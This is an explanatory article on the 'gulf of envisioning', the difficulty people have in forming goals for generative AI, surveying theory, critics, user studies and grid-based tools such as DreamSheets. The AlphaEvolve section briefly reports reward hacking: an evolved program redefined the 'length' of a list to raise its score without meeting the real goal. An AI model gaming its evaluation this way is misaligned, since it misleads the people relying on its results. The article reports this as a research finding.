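# The gulf of envisioning: how interfaces help people form goals for generative AI

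## The difficulty of imagining what to ask for: the idea and its origin

In human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, the gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's first, vague intention and a request that foresees what a generative AI model could produce and how to get it. Subramonyam, Pondoc and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* for large language models, which generate text by predicting likely words and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. The five researchers, four at Stanford University and one at the University of Michigan, circulated the paper as a preprint before presenting it in 2024 at CHI, the field's main conference.

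In their example, someone who has to speak at a celebration can type "Write a toast for Taylor" and get a fluent toast within seconds. The request leaves almost everything open, including the occasion, how long the speaker has, and whether the guests expect jokes. A fuller request that specifies the occasion, length, tone and content is much more likely to produce a toast that suits the occasion. Typing it takes perhaps another minute, but thinking of it is harder because the speaker has to picture a toast that does not exist yet, notice how toasts can differ, and decide which differences matter for Taylor.

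### Norman's seven stages and two gulfs

Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins suggested the word "gulf" in the mid-1980s while revising a text on interface design with the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) observed that people think in terms of their own goals, which often don't match the physical controls that machines offer. A bather cares about how warm the water is and how fast it flows, but an old-fashioned bath has one tap for hot and one for cold. To warm the water without changing the flow, the bather must turn both taps at once. The gulf of execution is this gap between what a user wants to do and the actions a system offers for doing it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system shows and the user's understanding of what it did.

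Norman divided the crossing of the two gulfs into seven stages. The user establishes a goal, which Norman defined as the state a person wishes to reach, and forms an intention, the decision to act to reach it. The user then specifies a sequence of actions and executes it. Finally, the user perceives the state of the system, interprets it, and evaluates it against the goal and the intention. Norman offered the stages as an approximation and warned that people skip, repeat and reorder them.

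His worked example is a letter written on a word processor of the time. The writer prints a draft, dislikes how it looks and decides to improve it. That intention gives little hint of what to do. Before having anything to type, the writer must do some problem-solving to narrow the intention twice, first to changing the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs, and then to replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file.

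Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, treated the gulfs as distances and examined what shortens them. They defined semantic distance as the gap between what a user wants to say and what the interface lets them say, which depends on whether the user can express the wish at all and whether they can do so concisely. They also described a trade-off between specialized interfaces, which make one kind of task easy but rule out others, and general ones, which permit everything but leave the user to work out how. They called the extreme case of generality the "Turing tar-pit", the computer scientist Alan Perlis's term for a system in which everything is possible but nothing interesting is easy.

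Forming the intention, the second of Norman's stages, got little attention in the decades that followed. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that most HCI research takes the user's intention as given. Someone who clicks the Bold button presumably wants bold text, and the designer has no need to ask why. This neglect did little harm, because graphical software gives people a lot of help. Menus and buttons show what is possible, and Norman had already noted that such reminders help users form intentions. With familiar software, people can also imagine a result before acting. A writer about to type a very long section heading can picture how clumsy it will look on the page and choose a shorter one. Doing this depends on a mental model of the system, a working idea of how it will respond.

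### From a goal to an output

Language models remove much of this help. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish them from earlier software in three ways. *Functional flexibility* is the range of things a system can do. A cash machine handles a fixed list of transactions, but a language model can rewrite a difficult text for a five-year-old though nobody programmed it to. *Intent specificity* is how precisely users must state what they want. Early natural-language interfaces to databases required exact syntax, whereas a chatbot accepts a five-word prompt about Taylor. *Output determinacy* is how far an input fixes the result. A word processor responds to a command the same way every time, while one prompt can produce many different toasts.

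Together these properties produce what the paper calls a paradox. An interface that accepts anything seems as though it should be the easiest to use, yet users have more to work out in their heads, because no menu breaks the task into parts and they have no mental model for predicting what a given wording will produce. In a conventional program the user translates an intention into clicks, whereas with a language model the input is the intention itself, put into words. Someone who has not yet formed an intention can still type something and get a finished-looking answer.

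The paper describes three routes from goal to output, and uses a Wikipedia article about chocolate to show where each runs into trouble. The shortest route is to type only the goal. This is a sensible way to save effort, and since the models learned from Wikipedia, the article may well be good enough. But the user has skipped the planning a writer normally does and must go straight to judging whether the article covers what it should and how it could be better. People who never decided what the article should contain have little to compare it with, and may simply accept it. The paper calls this the *intentionality gap*, after the philosophers' word for the capacity of a thought to be about something. It distinguishes this gap from the gulf of evaluation, which arises when a system gives unclear feedback. Here the text may be perfectly clear, but the user lacks a standard to judge it by.

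A user can also take longer and plan the article first, then put its topics, structure, length, sources and tone into the prompt. The paper calls this mental work *envisioning* and explains its difficulty through research on how people write. Writers plan a little, write a little, review what they have and plan again. To write a detailed prompt, they have to plan without the half-finished page that usually helps them decide what comes next. The paper compares this to giving someone instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

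Users can also face two other gaps. The first is the *capability gap*, where a user does not know which choices to spell out for the model or how to divide the task into steps it can handle. For example, a human editor cutting a two-page text to one page would make many choices about which nuances to keep and which details to drop, and a user may not know which of these the model needs to be told. The second is called the *instruction gap* in the CHI version of the paper. Even a user with a clear plan may not know how to word it, because small changes of phrasing that a human reader would hardly notice can lead a model to a very different output.

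The remaining route is to use a dedicated tool. The user moves the model's draft into a word processor, or works in a program with a built-in model, and uses the tool's structure (templates, headings, editing commands) to develop intentions along the way. The authors expect this to reduce both the judging and the trial and error. Most of the interfaces researchers have since built for this purpose take this route, since they put something visible between the user's first vague wish and the final output.

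The names of the gaps have changed. The CHI paper's instruction gap is called the "language gap" in the preprint. *Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025), a one-page abstract for the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, made a larger change by restating the theory and rearranging the definitions.

| | 2023 preprint | 2024 CHI paper | 2025 abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | whether the model can accomplish the task | which intentions the model can carry out | what to expect in the output |
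| Instruction gap | how to instruct the model (as "language gap") | how to say what the user needs | how to give instructions for the task |
| Intentionality gap | how to evaluate the output | what to expect, and how to evaluate the output | what the task should be |

"What to expect" was thus part of the intentionality gap in 2024 but part of the capability gap in 2025. The intentionality gap also moved from the end of the process, when the user judges the output, to the beginning, when the user decides what they want. Deciding and judging are closely connected, since people who have not decided what they want cannot judge what they get. From here on, *capability gap* means not knowing what the model can do for the task, or how to break the task down for it. *Instruction gap* means not knowing which words will make the model do what the user intends. *Intentionality gap* means lacking a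 clear enough idea of the wanted result to judge the output.

### A theory without an experiment

Subramonyam and colleagues based their account on cognitive science and on earlier studies of people who struggled with prompts. They analyzed existing software, beginning with three products as they stood in 2023, rather than running an experiment on users.

ChatGPT's start page showed sample prompts, which gave users a rough idea of what the model could do but too little detail to plan with. Users could regenerate an answer or edit an earlier prompt, but according to the paper, they could not compare previous outputs side by side, which made it hard to learn what a change of wording had done. They could also save "custom instructions" for all their chats, but they had to know in advance what they would want.

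Spellburst, a research tool for artists who make images with code, goes further. It shows each version of an artwork as a node on a canvas, and artists can branch from a version, merge two, or ask for an explanation of how two differ. As they type, the tool completes their prompts from a crowdsourced vocabulary of image transformations. Subramonyam and Pondoc helped make Spellburst, so it is unsurprising that it fits the theory well. The third product, the code editor Cursor, lets programmers attach files and documentation to a request, then rerun it without them to see what difference they made. Its sample tasks, such as "fix a bug", were as coarse as ChatGPT's.

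The authors then examined 12 systems, choosing ones that they could try out or watch in a video with a technical description, and grouped the features they found into six design patterns:

- lay out prompts and outputs visually, so that users can trace which path led to which result;
- suggest ideas for prompts, as the note-taking program Notion does when it offers "professional" or "casual" under a change of tone;
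- return several outputs for one prompt;
- attach explanations to the output;
- add prompting techniques suited to the domain behind the scenes;
- let users edit outputs by hand.

They present the list as a starting point and do not claim it is complete. It records what designers had tried by 2023. If a feature appears in several products, we know that several teams thought it worth building, but that is weaker than evidence that it helps people form goals.

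Much everyday writing is routine, and the authors concede that the careful mental work they describe may be rare. They also expect people to differ greatly in how readily they derive intentions from a goal. They propose testing the theory by comparing the results of prompts that make the user's intention evident, but they had not yet done so. Subramonyam and Seifert say they based their model on records (protocols) of people's interactions with generative AI, but the abstract reports no numbers from these records.

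Parts of the description are also out of date. The preprint contrasts chatbots with human partners because language models could not remember earlier conversations, but companies have since added memory features. These let users repeat their preferences less often, but they don't help a user who has no preference yet. Whether better models will close that part of the gulf is a separate question.

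### Why not simply try again?

Subramonyam and colleagues argue that iteration has drawbacks, even though a speaker can say that the first toast is too long and too solemn and have another in seconds. Each round means reading a whole text, working out what is wrong with it and rewording the request. The speaker also risks design fixation, the tendency to stay close to the first example one sees and leave alternatives unexplored. A speaker who starts from a solemn toast may ask for a shorter solemn toast and never consider a funny story.

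*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, a paper by Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues from the same 2024 conference, adds a reason why the rounds may teach users less than one would hope. A poor output may come from a vague prompt, a task beyond the model, or an unlucky sample. Depending on the cause, the user might need to reword the prompt, break the task up, give up, or run the same prompt again, but the output rarely shows which cause is responsible. Changing one part of a prompt can also alter parts of the result that the user was happy with.

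These are good reasons to think iteration takes a lot of effort, but they don't show that it fails. According to the theory, people plan best when they have something half-finished in front of them, and even a bad first toast gives them that. Seeing it may be how the speaker discovers that the toast should be funny. The open question is whether people get further, for the same effort, by revising one output after another or by using an interface that shows them several possibilities or the ways in which results can differ. Cognitive theory alone cannot answer that, which is why user studies matter so much for this subject.

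### Is it the gulf of execution under a new name?

A more damaging objection is that the idea is not new. Norman wrote that people bridge the gulf of execution in four segments, the first of which is forming the intention. On that reading, Subramonyam and colleagues have treated one part of an existing gulf as a separate gulf. Their account of how the two gulfs relate has also changed. In the preprint, a prompt box clearly has a gulf of execution, since nothing on the screen suggests how to structure a request. In the CHI version, language models narrow that gulf, and in the 2025 abstract, the gulf of envisioning replaces it.

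The objection is right about the history, but Norman's letter example shows a remaining difference. The writer first intended to improve the letter's appearance, but could not do so with a word processor before deciding what a better appearance would be. Having decided, the writer also knew what to check for on the new printout. A language model accepts the request "make this letter look better" and returns a finished letter. The user has crossed the gulf of execution without forming a specific intention, and notices the omission only when judging the result. Because the old difficulty now appears at this later stage, it calls for a different remedy. Better controls, or a model that follows instructions more faithfully, help people who know what they want, but people who don't know yet need a way to see what they could want.

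The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen has a different criticism of the prompt box. In *The Articulation Barrier*, Nielsen (2023) argued that prompts require writing skills that many people lack. His evidence was a set of reading tests that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave to almost a quarter of a million people aged 16 to 65 between 2012 and 2017. In most rich countries, about half of those tested fell below the level at which a reader can build up meaning across longer stretches of text. Since writing is generally harder than reading, Nielsen inferred that at least as many would struggle to write good prompts, and he guessed that about 10% of people could make advanced use of the tools.

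This corresponds roughly to the instruction gap, and the evidence for it is indirect. Nielsen found no large international study of writing skill, and he did not observe anyone prompting. One of his examples suggests a problem other than literacy. He imagines a department head who gives the IT department a specification for new software and, as decades of experience would predict, gets back something that does not do the job. Department heads can generally write, but they have trouble foreseeing what they will need, which is much closer to envisioning.

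In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) analysed 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025, and found that requests had become more indirect, implicit and fragmentary. One might have expected prompts to grow fuller as people gained experience if good results depended on articulate prose. However, the study compares two samples of conversations and does not follow the same people over time. Briefer prompts also do not prove that users were getting what they wanted, since users may equally have been stating a bare goal and accepting whatever the model produced.

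Nielsen later widened his concept of the articulation barrier. His *Prompt Augmentation* (2025) collected six design patterns to address the barrier, including galleries of styles that users choose from. In *Intent by Discovery*, he applies the term to goals that are hard to put into words at all, such as the shape of something, and to preferences that users have to restate in every session. He adds that a usable intent contains the desired outcome, the constraints on it, and a limit on what the system may do by itself. "Plan my Chicago trip" leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and whether the AI may buy the tickets. This broader articulation barrier overlaps a good deal with the gulf of envisioning.

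Tankelevitch and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the demands that generative AI places on metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They compare the user to a manager who delegates work to a team. The manager has to be clear about the goal, divide it into tasks that others can carry out, and know how far to trust his or her own judgement of the results. When people do a job themselves, much of this stays unspoken. Someone writing to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking "I need a respectful tone", but a prompt may have to state who the reader is and what tone is right. Tankelevitch and colleagues sort these demands into self-awareness, task decomposition, well-adjusted confidence and the flexibility to change strategy. The intentionality gap is close to a lack of self-awareness about goals, and the capability gap is close to a lack of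 task decomposition.

Their account has a practical advantage because psychologists already have ways to teach metacognitive abilities and to measure them, such as by comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. Having to spell out one's goals is tiring, but it may train people to know what they want, so an interface that spares them the effort could also deprive them of the training. The paper calls this plausible and suggests that there are friendlier ways to achieve the same end.

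Morris (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind who works in both AI and HCI, drew the most radical conclusion, that the industry should phase out prompting. In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, an opinion piece for *Communications of the ACM*, she described the prompt as a test and debugging interface for engineers that had become the standard interface for everyone. She argued that prompting only resembles natural language. People in conversation read each other's cues and ask when something is unclear, whereas prompts can succeed or fail on details of spelling and punctuation, and image generators often responded better to obscure strings of words than to plain English. Some systems also rewrote users' prompts behind the scenes, and she took this as further evidence that people could not write good ones unaided.

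A model that handles plain language well would resolve most of these complaints, which concern the instruction gap. But Morris also wrote that even a true natural-language interface could leave novices unsure how to proceed because it is so open-ended. She thought menus or templates might serve them better by showing what is possible, so that they can recognise options instead of recalling them. She also suggested sketching for images, and systems that take more initiative in asking people what they prefer. Her forecast that within a few years people would look back on prompting as a fad of the early 2020s has held up less well so far, and Nielsen's later essay still treats the chat box as the current interface.

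The newer term is now in some use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a long survey by a large group at Stanford, puts bridging the gulf of envisioning first among four challenges in designing such systems. This is weak evidence of wider acceptance, because most of the term's inventors also work at Stanford.

### How user studies measure success

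Researchers who build an interface to narrow the gulf usually test it against a *baseline*, the ordinary interface for the same task, most often a chat or prompt box. In a *within-subjects* study, every participant uses both. Comparing each person with himself or herself largely cancels out differences in talent and taste, so a fairly small group can be enough to detect a large effect. But participants carry ideas, practice and fatigue from the first session into the second, so researchers vary the order of the tools and often change the task. In a *between-subjects* study, each participant uses only one tool. This prevents carry-over but requires more people, because one group may happen to have better designers. In either kind of study, participants may guess which tool the researchers made and rate it generously.

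Many studies ask participants how well the tool supported them. Cherry and Latulipe developed a standard questionnaire for this, the Creativity Support Index (CSI), in *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*. It covers exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. The CSI records people's experience of using a tool, and someone can greatly enjoy exploring with it but still end up with a worse poster.

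Researchers assess the finished work using *blind ratings*, in which judges score each piece without knowing which tool produced it, so they cannot favour the new system. Judges can say whether a design is original or well made, but not whether it is what its maker hoped for, which is a central question for the gulf of envisioning.

*Embedding diversity* measures how much a set of outputs varies. A model turns each output into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that outputs with similar content receive vectors pointing in similar directions. For *n* outputs with vectors v₁ to vₙ, the diversity *D* is the mean cosine distance over all pairs:

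$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine similarity of two outputs, which equals 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the factor in front averages the distances over all pairs. For example, three toasts with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so their diversity is 0.3. Adding an irrelevant output, such as a cake recipe, would raise the diversity score, so researchers also need to measure quality.

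## What people do when they have to state the goal themselves: four observed groups

Researchers recorded people's trouble with prompts before the gulf of envisioning had a name. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched ten people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot that guides cooks through recipes. The participants thought aloud, meaning that they said what was going through their minds as they worked. They changed the chatbot's instructions by trial and error and drew general rules from single results. According to Chuniversiteit, a site that summarises software research, none of them used the feature for testing prompts systematically. They knew what the chatbot was for, so their problem was mostly an instruction gap. A year later, interviews with users of image generators brought out a further doubt. A marketing manager told Sun,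 Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI in the Wild*, that the image generator Midjourney always left something out, and that she could not tell whether the fault was hers or the technology's. The head of a public relations agency had tried about 25 prompts for a picture of one road splitting into two, and never got it. Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024), who interviewed 19 users of an image generator, put the same doubt into their title, *Is It AI or Is It Me?*

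Observers also have trouble telling a user who has no clear goal from one whose clear request the model ignored, because both dislike the result, change the prompt and try again. Knowing who chose the goal helps, since someone who has to reproduce a given picture already has a goal, while someone free to make anything may not. Four studies from 2026 differ considerably in who chose the goal.

### Artists and hobbyists with Leonardo AI

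Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, studied how creative people learn an unfamiliar image generator. They interviewed three artists and five hobbyists in sessions of about 45 minutes, in which participants explored Leonardo AI. The researchers suggested three tasks: generating an image from text, training a model on example images, and turning a sketch into a detailed picture. Participants chose which tasks to try and worked at their own pace.

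Most of them learned by clicking around. One man, who made posters for his coffee shop with generative AI, called his method "all try and fail" and still preferred it to paying someone. Leonardo AI offered much more than a text box, but labels such as "training dataset" and "model description" meant little to the participants. One of them ignored the unfamiliar controls: "I just type in the box that looks like it's for typing." Another wanted to know what "creativity strength" did. (It sets how far the result may depart from the picture the user supplied.)

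This is a capability gap, and partly Norman's gulf of execution, because the controls were on the screen and the only obstacle was their names. The interviews provide little evidence about the intentionality gap. The researchers had suggested the tasks and supplied the sketch, so participants did not need to imagine a result of their own.

Liu and colleagues later observed 17 other creatives, who thought aloud while using a different tool, OpenArt AI. For half the tasks, they had a short illustrated guide to how image generators work. The text-to-image tasks came with target pictures, so participants knew what the result should look like. They still ran into trouble, and several blamed their own wording. "It's all about the prompt," said one, who thought the AI had done its best. Liu and colleagues consider this a misunderstanding, because image models have limits and their results vary by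 chance. But they do not report how often the model was actually at fault, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from the instruction gap and how much from model failure.

The participants' own accounts of their understanding and confusion were not always reliable. Ten of the 17 had agreed beforehand that they understood how image generators work inside, yet many believed the tools search for images online and combine them. One man rated himself "not confused" after a task in which his first few images lacked the required cat. When an interviewer asked about the missing cat, he admitted the task had been a little confusing.

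### Students building 3D worlds

In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) set a much more open task by asking 24 people, most of them students, to create any world they liked in Marble and refine it until they were satisfied or wanted to stop. Marble, made by World Labs, turns a description into a 3D environment that the user can move through on screen. It also accepts other kinds of input, which Pyae excluded to study language alone. All the participants already used tools such as ChatGPT, but most had little or no experience of virtual reality. They thought aloud for 30 to 45 minutes while a researcher answered questions about the controls and gave no advice on what to write.

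Participants had little trouble finding a theme in their own lives and interests, and asked for a family Christmas, a concert stage, or the Ayeyarwady River with a pagoda. They had much more trouble arranging the world. Their prompts seldom specified layout, scale or relative position, and when a world disappointed them they mostly added items, such as beach chairs and bungalows. Pyae calls this *asymmetric expressibility*, meaning that people can easily tell the system what a world is about but have little control over its spatial layout.

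Pyae attributes the problem to language, which conveys mood well but proportions badly. In this report's terms, that would be an instruction gap. But one of the study's examples suggests that the model was the cause. A participant had a clear goal and stated it in plain words: only one table, some sofas and three people sitting. Marble did not reliably produce them.

Another possible explanation for prompts that omit the layout entirely is that the person never pictured where the furniture would go, and noticed that the room felt wrong only on entering it. This would be an intentionality gap. Pyae asked participants to describe their intended world before they wrote a prompt, which is the right time to find out. However, the descriptions quoted in the paper cover themes and scenes and do not show how much of the layout people had in mind.

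Several beginners took a while to find the prompt box, and an observer described one novice as confused by the interface and "unsure where to start". Other participants used their first prompts to test what Marble could do. One wrote a deliberately general description to see how it handled simple instructions, and another tried out windows and lighting before attempting a whole scene. This is a sensible way to close a capability gap, but it was slow with Marble. A world usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate and sometimes more than 30, so participants could make only a few per session. One ran out of credits before he could make a third.

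Pyae concludes that participants typically knew what they wanted to change, but that long waits, hidden buttons and costs stopped them from doing it. This is convincing for those who named a change aloud, but harder to judge for the man whose second world looked no different from his first despite the details he had added. He wrote a new prompt from scratch and "got exactly as he wanted". He may have found better words or a clearer idea, or the model may have produced a better sample by chance.

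### Spreadsheet users with an AI agent

A spreadsheet task demands less imagination, but people can still leave a lot unsaid. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), eight people had 15 minutes to plan the restocking of a food warehouse. They had to calculate the cost of maintaining the inventory, given current stock and sales rates, with the help of an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps by itself) inside Microsoft Excel. Six of the eight used spreadsheets daily, and all of them often used language models. The agent did not help with the opening request, but after each step it paused, explained in plain language what it had done, and let the user correct that step.

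Three of the eight struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions. They usually began with a broad request that left out the assumptions, constraints or standards that should govern the work. A restocking task illustrates this capability gap. Someone has to decide how many weeks of sales the new stock should cover. If the user does not, the agent will, and the user may never notice that there was a decision to make.

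All eight also wanted what the researchers call a "second pair of eyes" to point out problems they had not considered. One spoke of "unknown unknowns". They could see every step the agent took but still did not know what to question, which is close to the intentionality gap.

Sabouri and colleagues attribute both complaints to the gulf of envisioning, but a brief request can have other causes. Because the researchers set the goal, a participant may not have cared much about an imaginary warehouse. Another may have expected the agent to choose a sensible default, as a colleague would. The study also does not report how often the agent misread an adequate instruction.

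The team then built a fuller version, PISTA, which starts by showing an editable list of decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. Sixteen people tried both PISTA and a plain agent, and nine of them used the list. Participants completed about the same share of subtasks with each (53% with PISTA and 50% with the plain agent), but they rated PISTA more helpful and could explain more fully what it had done. This comparison could hardly show whether the list helps people form goals, because the researchers had asked a financial expert to confirm that the tasks were unambiguous. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that PISTA's suggestions assume that users know their goals, and add that users face the gulf again whenever they have to put a correction into words.

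### Mathematicians and "intentmaking"

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for solutions to mathematical problems by having language models repeatedly rewrite a computer program and scoring each version. The user has to supply a description of the problem, a simple program to start from, and an evaluation function, which is the code that does the scoring. A full run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, so specifying the problem badly can waste a lot of time and computation.

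Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026) followed 11 university mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months on research problems of their own choice. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and designed the interface, analysed interviews, messages and the records of more than 2,300 experiments. The participants had considerable help. A chat assistant turned a short description into a complete specification, a quick test run showed how the specification behaved, and DeepMind staff helped each participant formulate a first question.

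Most participants wrote very little at first, though some pasted in a long, careful description. One "deliberately didn't spend too long trying to think about what I wanted", expecting it to be easier to correct the assistant's guess. Bäuerle and colleagues report that users treated the first machine-written specification as "a disposable starting point". They ran quick tests, looked at the resulting scores and pictures, and changed the specification before starting a full search. Even then, they rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One participant's log contains a series of short runs, followed by runs of several days once the set-up had improved.

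The researchers call this *intentmaking*, the iterative process of discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. They pair it with *sensemaking*, an established HCI term for working out what a large body of information means, and describe the mathematicians as alternating between the two. In this study, much of the planning that Subramonyam and colleagues place before the prompt happens after the first output, which partly supports the view that people can simply try again.

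Bäuerle and colleagues mention the gulf of envisioning in connection with kissing numbers, an old problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. DeepMind's own experts, who tried AlphaEvolve first, already knew their goal was to fit as many spheres as possible. They faced a capability gap, because they had to discover that AlphaEvolve did poorly when they asked for the arrangement directly, and better when they asked for a time-limited search that improved the arrangement and the search method together.

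In a similar case, a participant and the DeepMind team discussed how to slice the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions didn't show when the search was getting closer to one. The participant asked about partial scores and suggested rewarding attempts that slice most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The team therefore proposed a heavy penalty for every edge missed. The exchange changed how progress was measured but kept the same mathematical goal.

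Intentmaking thus covers both finding out what one wants and finding out how to specify it for a machine. Most of the detailed examples concern specification. The best evidence of people finding out what they want is the participant who put off thinking about the goal.

AlphaEvolve also produced failures in which the mathematician's goal was clear but the evaluation function did not fully express it. One program raised its score by redefining what the "length" of a list meant, which satisfied the function but not the goal. Such *reward hacks* were common, even though the interface automatically checked for known loopholes. They resemble the instruction gap, except that the inadequate instruction was code.

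### Why trial runs helped the experts

The novice in Pyae's study did not know where to start, and the hobbyist using Leonardo AI typed into the only box that looked familiar. The mathematicians' first requests were often as vague as these beginners' requests, but deliberately so, because they expected to learn something from the result.

Expertise probably accounts for part of this. A mathematician can look at a failed construction and see what is wrong with it, and participants often knew what a good answer would look like even when they had no finished specification. One was watching for scores around −0.5, which would have been mathematically interesting, and could tell that a run would never get there. Their expertise was in mathematics, though, and some rarely wrote code. Familiarity with the software is evidently not enough, since most of the people who left out their assumptions in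 the restocking task worked with spreadsheets every day.

The groups' circumstances also differed. The mathematicians had three months, the assistant, staff to consult, and no strict limits on computing. They could test a specification quickly before starting a long search, whereas Marble's users waited many minutes for every attempt. Some of Marble's users also began with deliberate probes, so the strategy is not limited to experts. None of the four studies gave beginners and experts the same tool and task, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from being able to run quick trials.

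### How common is the difficulty?

Small studies are good at discovering that a problem exists. If a difficulty affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that at least one person in a random sample of *n* has it is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a difficulty affects one user in ten, a study with eight participants has a 57% chance of including at least one person who has it, and a study with 24 has a 92% chance. Listening to people as they work can reveal things that a log of prompts cannot, such as that someone wrote a vague prompt on purpose. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) examined whether people revising their Midjourney prompts were adding details they had forgotten or adopting wording that works better with the model, though the revised prompt may look the same in either case.

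The same studies are poor at measuring how widespread a problem is. Three people out of eight is 38%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%, and even that assumes a random sample, whereas these participants were volunteers. Those in the 3D and spreadsheet studies were mostly young and used to AI, and the mathematicians were senior academics. The count of three may also be wrong, because it depends on what people happened to do or mention in a short session. The intentionality gap is especially easy to miss, since a user who accepts the first plausible answer may have nothing to complain about.

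Liu and colleagues' research shows how a small sample can mislead. Most of their eight interviewees preferred to experiment on their own, but when the team surveyed 159 creatives, only 30% named experimenting as their favourite way to learn, while 53% named third-party tutorials. The survey respondents were volunteers too, many from online communities. The survey asked how people learn to use image tools, so it did not measure how many of them know what picture they want.

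A study to measure the gulf would have to separate its causes. Researchers could ask people to describe the result they want before they see any output, then have a skilled prompter request it several times. If the prompter succeeds where the user failed, the user probably lacked the right words or did not know what the model could do. If the prompter also fails, the model is more likely the cause. People who cannot describe the result, or who abandon their description as soon as they see an alternative, had not yet settled on a goal.

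## DreamSheets and later systems that lay variations out in grids and maps

People who cannot describe the picture they want may still recognise it when they see it, which is one reason to show them many results at once. If the results are arranged so that neighbouring pictures come from prompts that differ by a single word, the viewer can also see how that word changed the picture.

Showing people a range of variations to choose from is older than prompting. *Design Galleries* (Marks, Andalman and colleagues, 1997) dealt with computer graphics and animation programs whose results depend on many numerical settings. The system sampled the possible settings and displayed a spread of the results, so an artist could choose by eye instead of adjusting settings one by one.

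Researchers call the set of possible results for a task its *design space*. The space's *dimensions* are the ways results can differ, such as a picture's subject, style and lighting, and each dimension has a list of possible values. Unlike a graphics program, a prompt box has no fixed list of settings to sample, so the user or the software has to decide what to vary.

### A spreadsheet of prompts and pictures

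DreamSheets leaves that decision to the user but offers help. Almeda, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues presented it in *Prompting for Discovery* (2024), at the same conference as the gulf of envisioning paper. It is an add-on for Google Sheets in which a cell can hold a prompt, part of a prompt or a picture. One function sends a prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 and returns a picture. The others send a request to a language model and write its answers into neighbouring cells. For example, `gpt_list("art styles", 4)` fills four cells with the names of styles. `alternatives` rewords a prompt, `embellish` adds detail to it, and `divergents` lists words that lead away from the one given.

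Users join these pieces with ordinary spreadsheet formulas and drag a formula across the sheet to fill a block with prompts and pictures. When they change a cell, the sheet regenerates every picture that depends on it. They can also set two numbers, the *seed* and the *guidance* value. The image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The seed fixes the starting noise, so pictures with the same seed often share a composition or colours. The guidance value controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture.

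Suppose a parent wants a picture for a child's bedroom and has no clearer goal than that. The parent types three subjects down the side of a sheet, lists four styles along the top, and uses one seed throughout. The twelve pictures might look like this:

| | watercolour | woodcut | pixel art | stained glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **fox** | pale, with soft edges | black and white | bright and blocky | a fox made of coloured panes |
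| **lighthouse** | pale, with soft edges | black and white | bright and blocky | a realistic lighthouse with one coloured window |
| **bicycle** | pale, seen from the side | black and white, seen from the side | bright and blocky, seen from the side | coloured panes, seen from the side |

In the woodcut column, the word "woodcut" has removed the colour from every subject. If all three pictures look too severe for a bedroom, the parent has learned that colour matters, which the original wish did not mention. In the last column, only the lighthouse does not look like stained glass. A parent who saw that picture alone might conclude that the model cannot imitate stained glass. The fox above it and the bicycle below it show that it can, so this is an instruction gap, and a different wording is worth trying.

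Every picture in the bicycle row shows the bicycle from the side, though no prompt mentioned a viewpoint. All twelve pictures share a seed, so the starting noise could be the cause. To check, the parent adds two more seeds for each cell, making 36 pictures. If the bicycles still appear from the side, the model probably tends to draw them that way, and viewpoint is a good dimension to vary next. Repeating each cell also guards against drawing general rules from single results, a mistake Zamfirescu-Pereira had seen novices make in his earlier study.

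The lighthouse example is invented, but an artist who tested DreamSheets ran into the same problem. He was trying the names of internet aesthetics as style words, and for "chillwave" the model produced literal ocean waves.

### Twelve people for an hour, five artists for two weeks

In the first of two studies, Almeda and colleagues gave 12 people a picture of a ruined Seattle and about 40 minutes to make three more that could belong to the same story. Seven of the 12 had little or no experience with image generators. Everyone finished and was satisfied with the results. They called the image function 4,737 times, an average of nearly 400 each, to make their 36 final pictures. One participant with little prompting experience said the spreadsheet helped with "navigating what exactly is changing within the image".

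The study had no baseline, so we cannot tell whether the participants would have been just as satisfied with a prompt box. The tutorial also influenced the beginners' grids a good deal, and two participants copied its examples directly.

In the second study, five experienced AI artists worked on their own projects for two weeks. The researchers asked them to spend 7 to 10 hours with the tool, and the artists made an average of 7,925 different pictures each. Even over 10 hours, that is a picture every four or five seconds. They must have skimmed most of them, since a larger grid does not increase how many options a person can take in.

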